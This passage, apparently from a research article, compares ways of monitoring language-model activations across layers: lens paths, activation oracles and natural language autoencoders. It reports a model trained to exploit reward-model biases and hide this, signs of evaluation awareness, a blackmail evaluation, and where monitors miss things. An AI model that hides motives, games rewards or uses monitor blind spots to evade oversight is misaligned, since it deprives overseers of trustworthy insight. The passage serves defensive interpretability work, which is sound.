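Paths from the tuned lens detected the attack perfectly or almost perfectly on five tasks. They usually did better than paths from the logit lens, although using an isolation forest narrowed the gap on several tasks, such as BoolQ (0.99 against 0.89). Detection worked best where the attack affected the answers most, and worst on SciQ, where the model still answered 62.6% of the questions correctly.

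But the single middle layer did just as well overall. The tuned lens path clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge and lost on MC TACO and SciQ. The experiment shows that the path contains a usable signal, but not that a monitor needs it. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because the path covers every layer but keeps only a few numbers from each, while the single-layer method keeps thousands of numbers from one layer.

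The comparison also lacks a detector that sees only the final layer's probabilities. On BoolQ, the attack reduced accuracy from 67.1% to zero, so those probabilities alone may have been unusual enough to reveal it. Testing whether the earlier layers add information would require comparing manipulated and normal prompts with matching final probabilities, as in the "yes" example.

This 2023 experiment tested one fixed attack message on a model that hadn't been trained as a chat assistant. The scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on 2026 agents, which read long documents and rarely choose from a short list of answers. Open-ended work also has no obvious set of words to follow through the layers. A modern version could instead follow probe scores for concepts such as deception, since those scores don't depend on the available answers.

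### Monitors that turn activations into text

Probes and prediction paths can only be used to investigate questions that someone has already thought of. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of that model with a small set of added trained weights. It receives the activations in place of some of its input tokens, followed by a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

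Using an activation oracle still requires choosing a layer. The experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) use layer 18 throughout. The study distinguishes between what an activation contains and what the oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no deception at layer 18, the concept may be missing from that layer, or the oracle may be unable to report it. Reading more layers would help only in the first case.

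*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and several tokens at once, and training it on better conversations. An oracle trained this way can in principle learn each layer's encoding and detect differences between layers, without anyone first converting the activations to a shared representation. The paper also warns about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. One layer could therefore look more informative than another just because the text is easier to reconstruct from it.

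Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their tool trains two language models together. The first describes an activation h in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Since the second model sees only the words, the description has to carry as much of the activation's content as possible. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. A monitor could still miss something that lies in the remaining 20–40%.

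Each autoencoder reads one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer mattered when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

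The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Both layers showed what the model was about to do, but only the earlier one showed why. Using a different method, Lindsey and colleagues had also found a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none at later layers.

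This is some of the best evidence against reducing a monitor to one shared reading, because the missing part was the root cause the auditors wanted to find. But it concerns one model with an artificial motive, and the team counted mentions by searching for certain words. The earlier autoencoder also started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned about the Oxford study. If the later ones started the same way, their omission of the root cause suggests that this learned information alone isn't enough and that the layer's activations contributed.

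The team then let an automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model with different sets of tools. The earlier layer's autoencoder let the auditor identify the root cause without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer didn't reliably help. The advantage disappeared when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, because it then found the invented study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect the model's odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number it found.

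An experiment with rhymes gives a weaker hint that the layer matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text and put it into the model. This consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. It had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6, and a gentler method that pushed the activation towards the new description worked only about half the time. The plan may have its main effect at another layer of Opus 4.6, but it may also be spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate.

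Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used these autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The team sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as positive if the description of any sampled token mentioned a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which it never wrote about being tested. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also counted as positive, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

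Sampling more tokens increases the chance of a false positive, just as checking more layers does. If each description wrongly mentioned a test 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 50 descriptions would produce a false positive in about 5% of transcripts. Reading six layers at each of the 50 tokens would raise that to about 26%. But sampling fewer tokens causes misses. On an evaluation that tests whether the model will blackmail someone, the autoencoder found less awareness of being tested than the model openly wrote down, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned it.

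The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They didn't test whether claims repeated across layers are also more likely to be true. A monitor would have to apply that requirement less strictly, because the later layer's descriptions in the audit left out the most important claim.

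Compute limits how many layers such a tool can cover. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens for one layer and 30 million for six. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a single layer of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors in production that build on tools for turning activations into text. Its interpretability team finds translating activations more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but considers the tools currently too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

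### Choosing a design

For most purposes, separate linear probes at several layers are a sensible starting point because they add almost no computation. In a model with 70 billion parameters and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, six probes need about 49,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about 70 billion. Merging the probes into one would save no noticeable computing time. Reviewing false alarms is the main burden, and developers can limit it by using harmless transcripts to set the thresholds jointly rather than one layer at a time.

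Human reviewers may prefer readings in a common vocabulary. A lens can provide this by translating each layer separately, so that a reviewer sees "Mars" at one layer and "red" at another. These translations can be improved without merging the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which refines the J-lens because some of the measurements that the J-lens averages are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a map to each cluster and learns how to weight the maps, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. The result is still one linear map per layer. In the team's preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. Crosscoders offer a similar compromise for features that don't correspond to words, since each feature has one activity but a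 separate direction at every layer.

The choice of translation method matters as much as keeping the layers separate, because a tuned lens also labels its readings by layer, but those readings can leave out the "Mars" step.

A single fused score is most useful for ranking many transcripts by how urgently someone should look at them. It performs well when a concept affects many layers and the layers' errors are largely independent. Developers can calculate it from the separate layer scores without changing them, which is safer than the approach of He and colleagues. Their fused concept vector resisted tampering at a single layer better than ordinary vectors did, but its training also penalises real differences between layers.

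Keeping the separate scores takes only six numbers per token and shows a reviewer which layer to examine next. For the transcript that scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the obvious next step is to get a written description of the third layer's activations at the tokens that raised the alarm. This requires an autoencoder for that layer, so a developer who can train only one or two should choose where to train them after seeing which layers' probes raise alarms.
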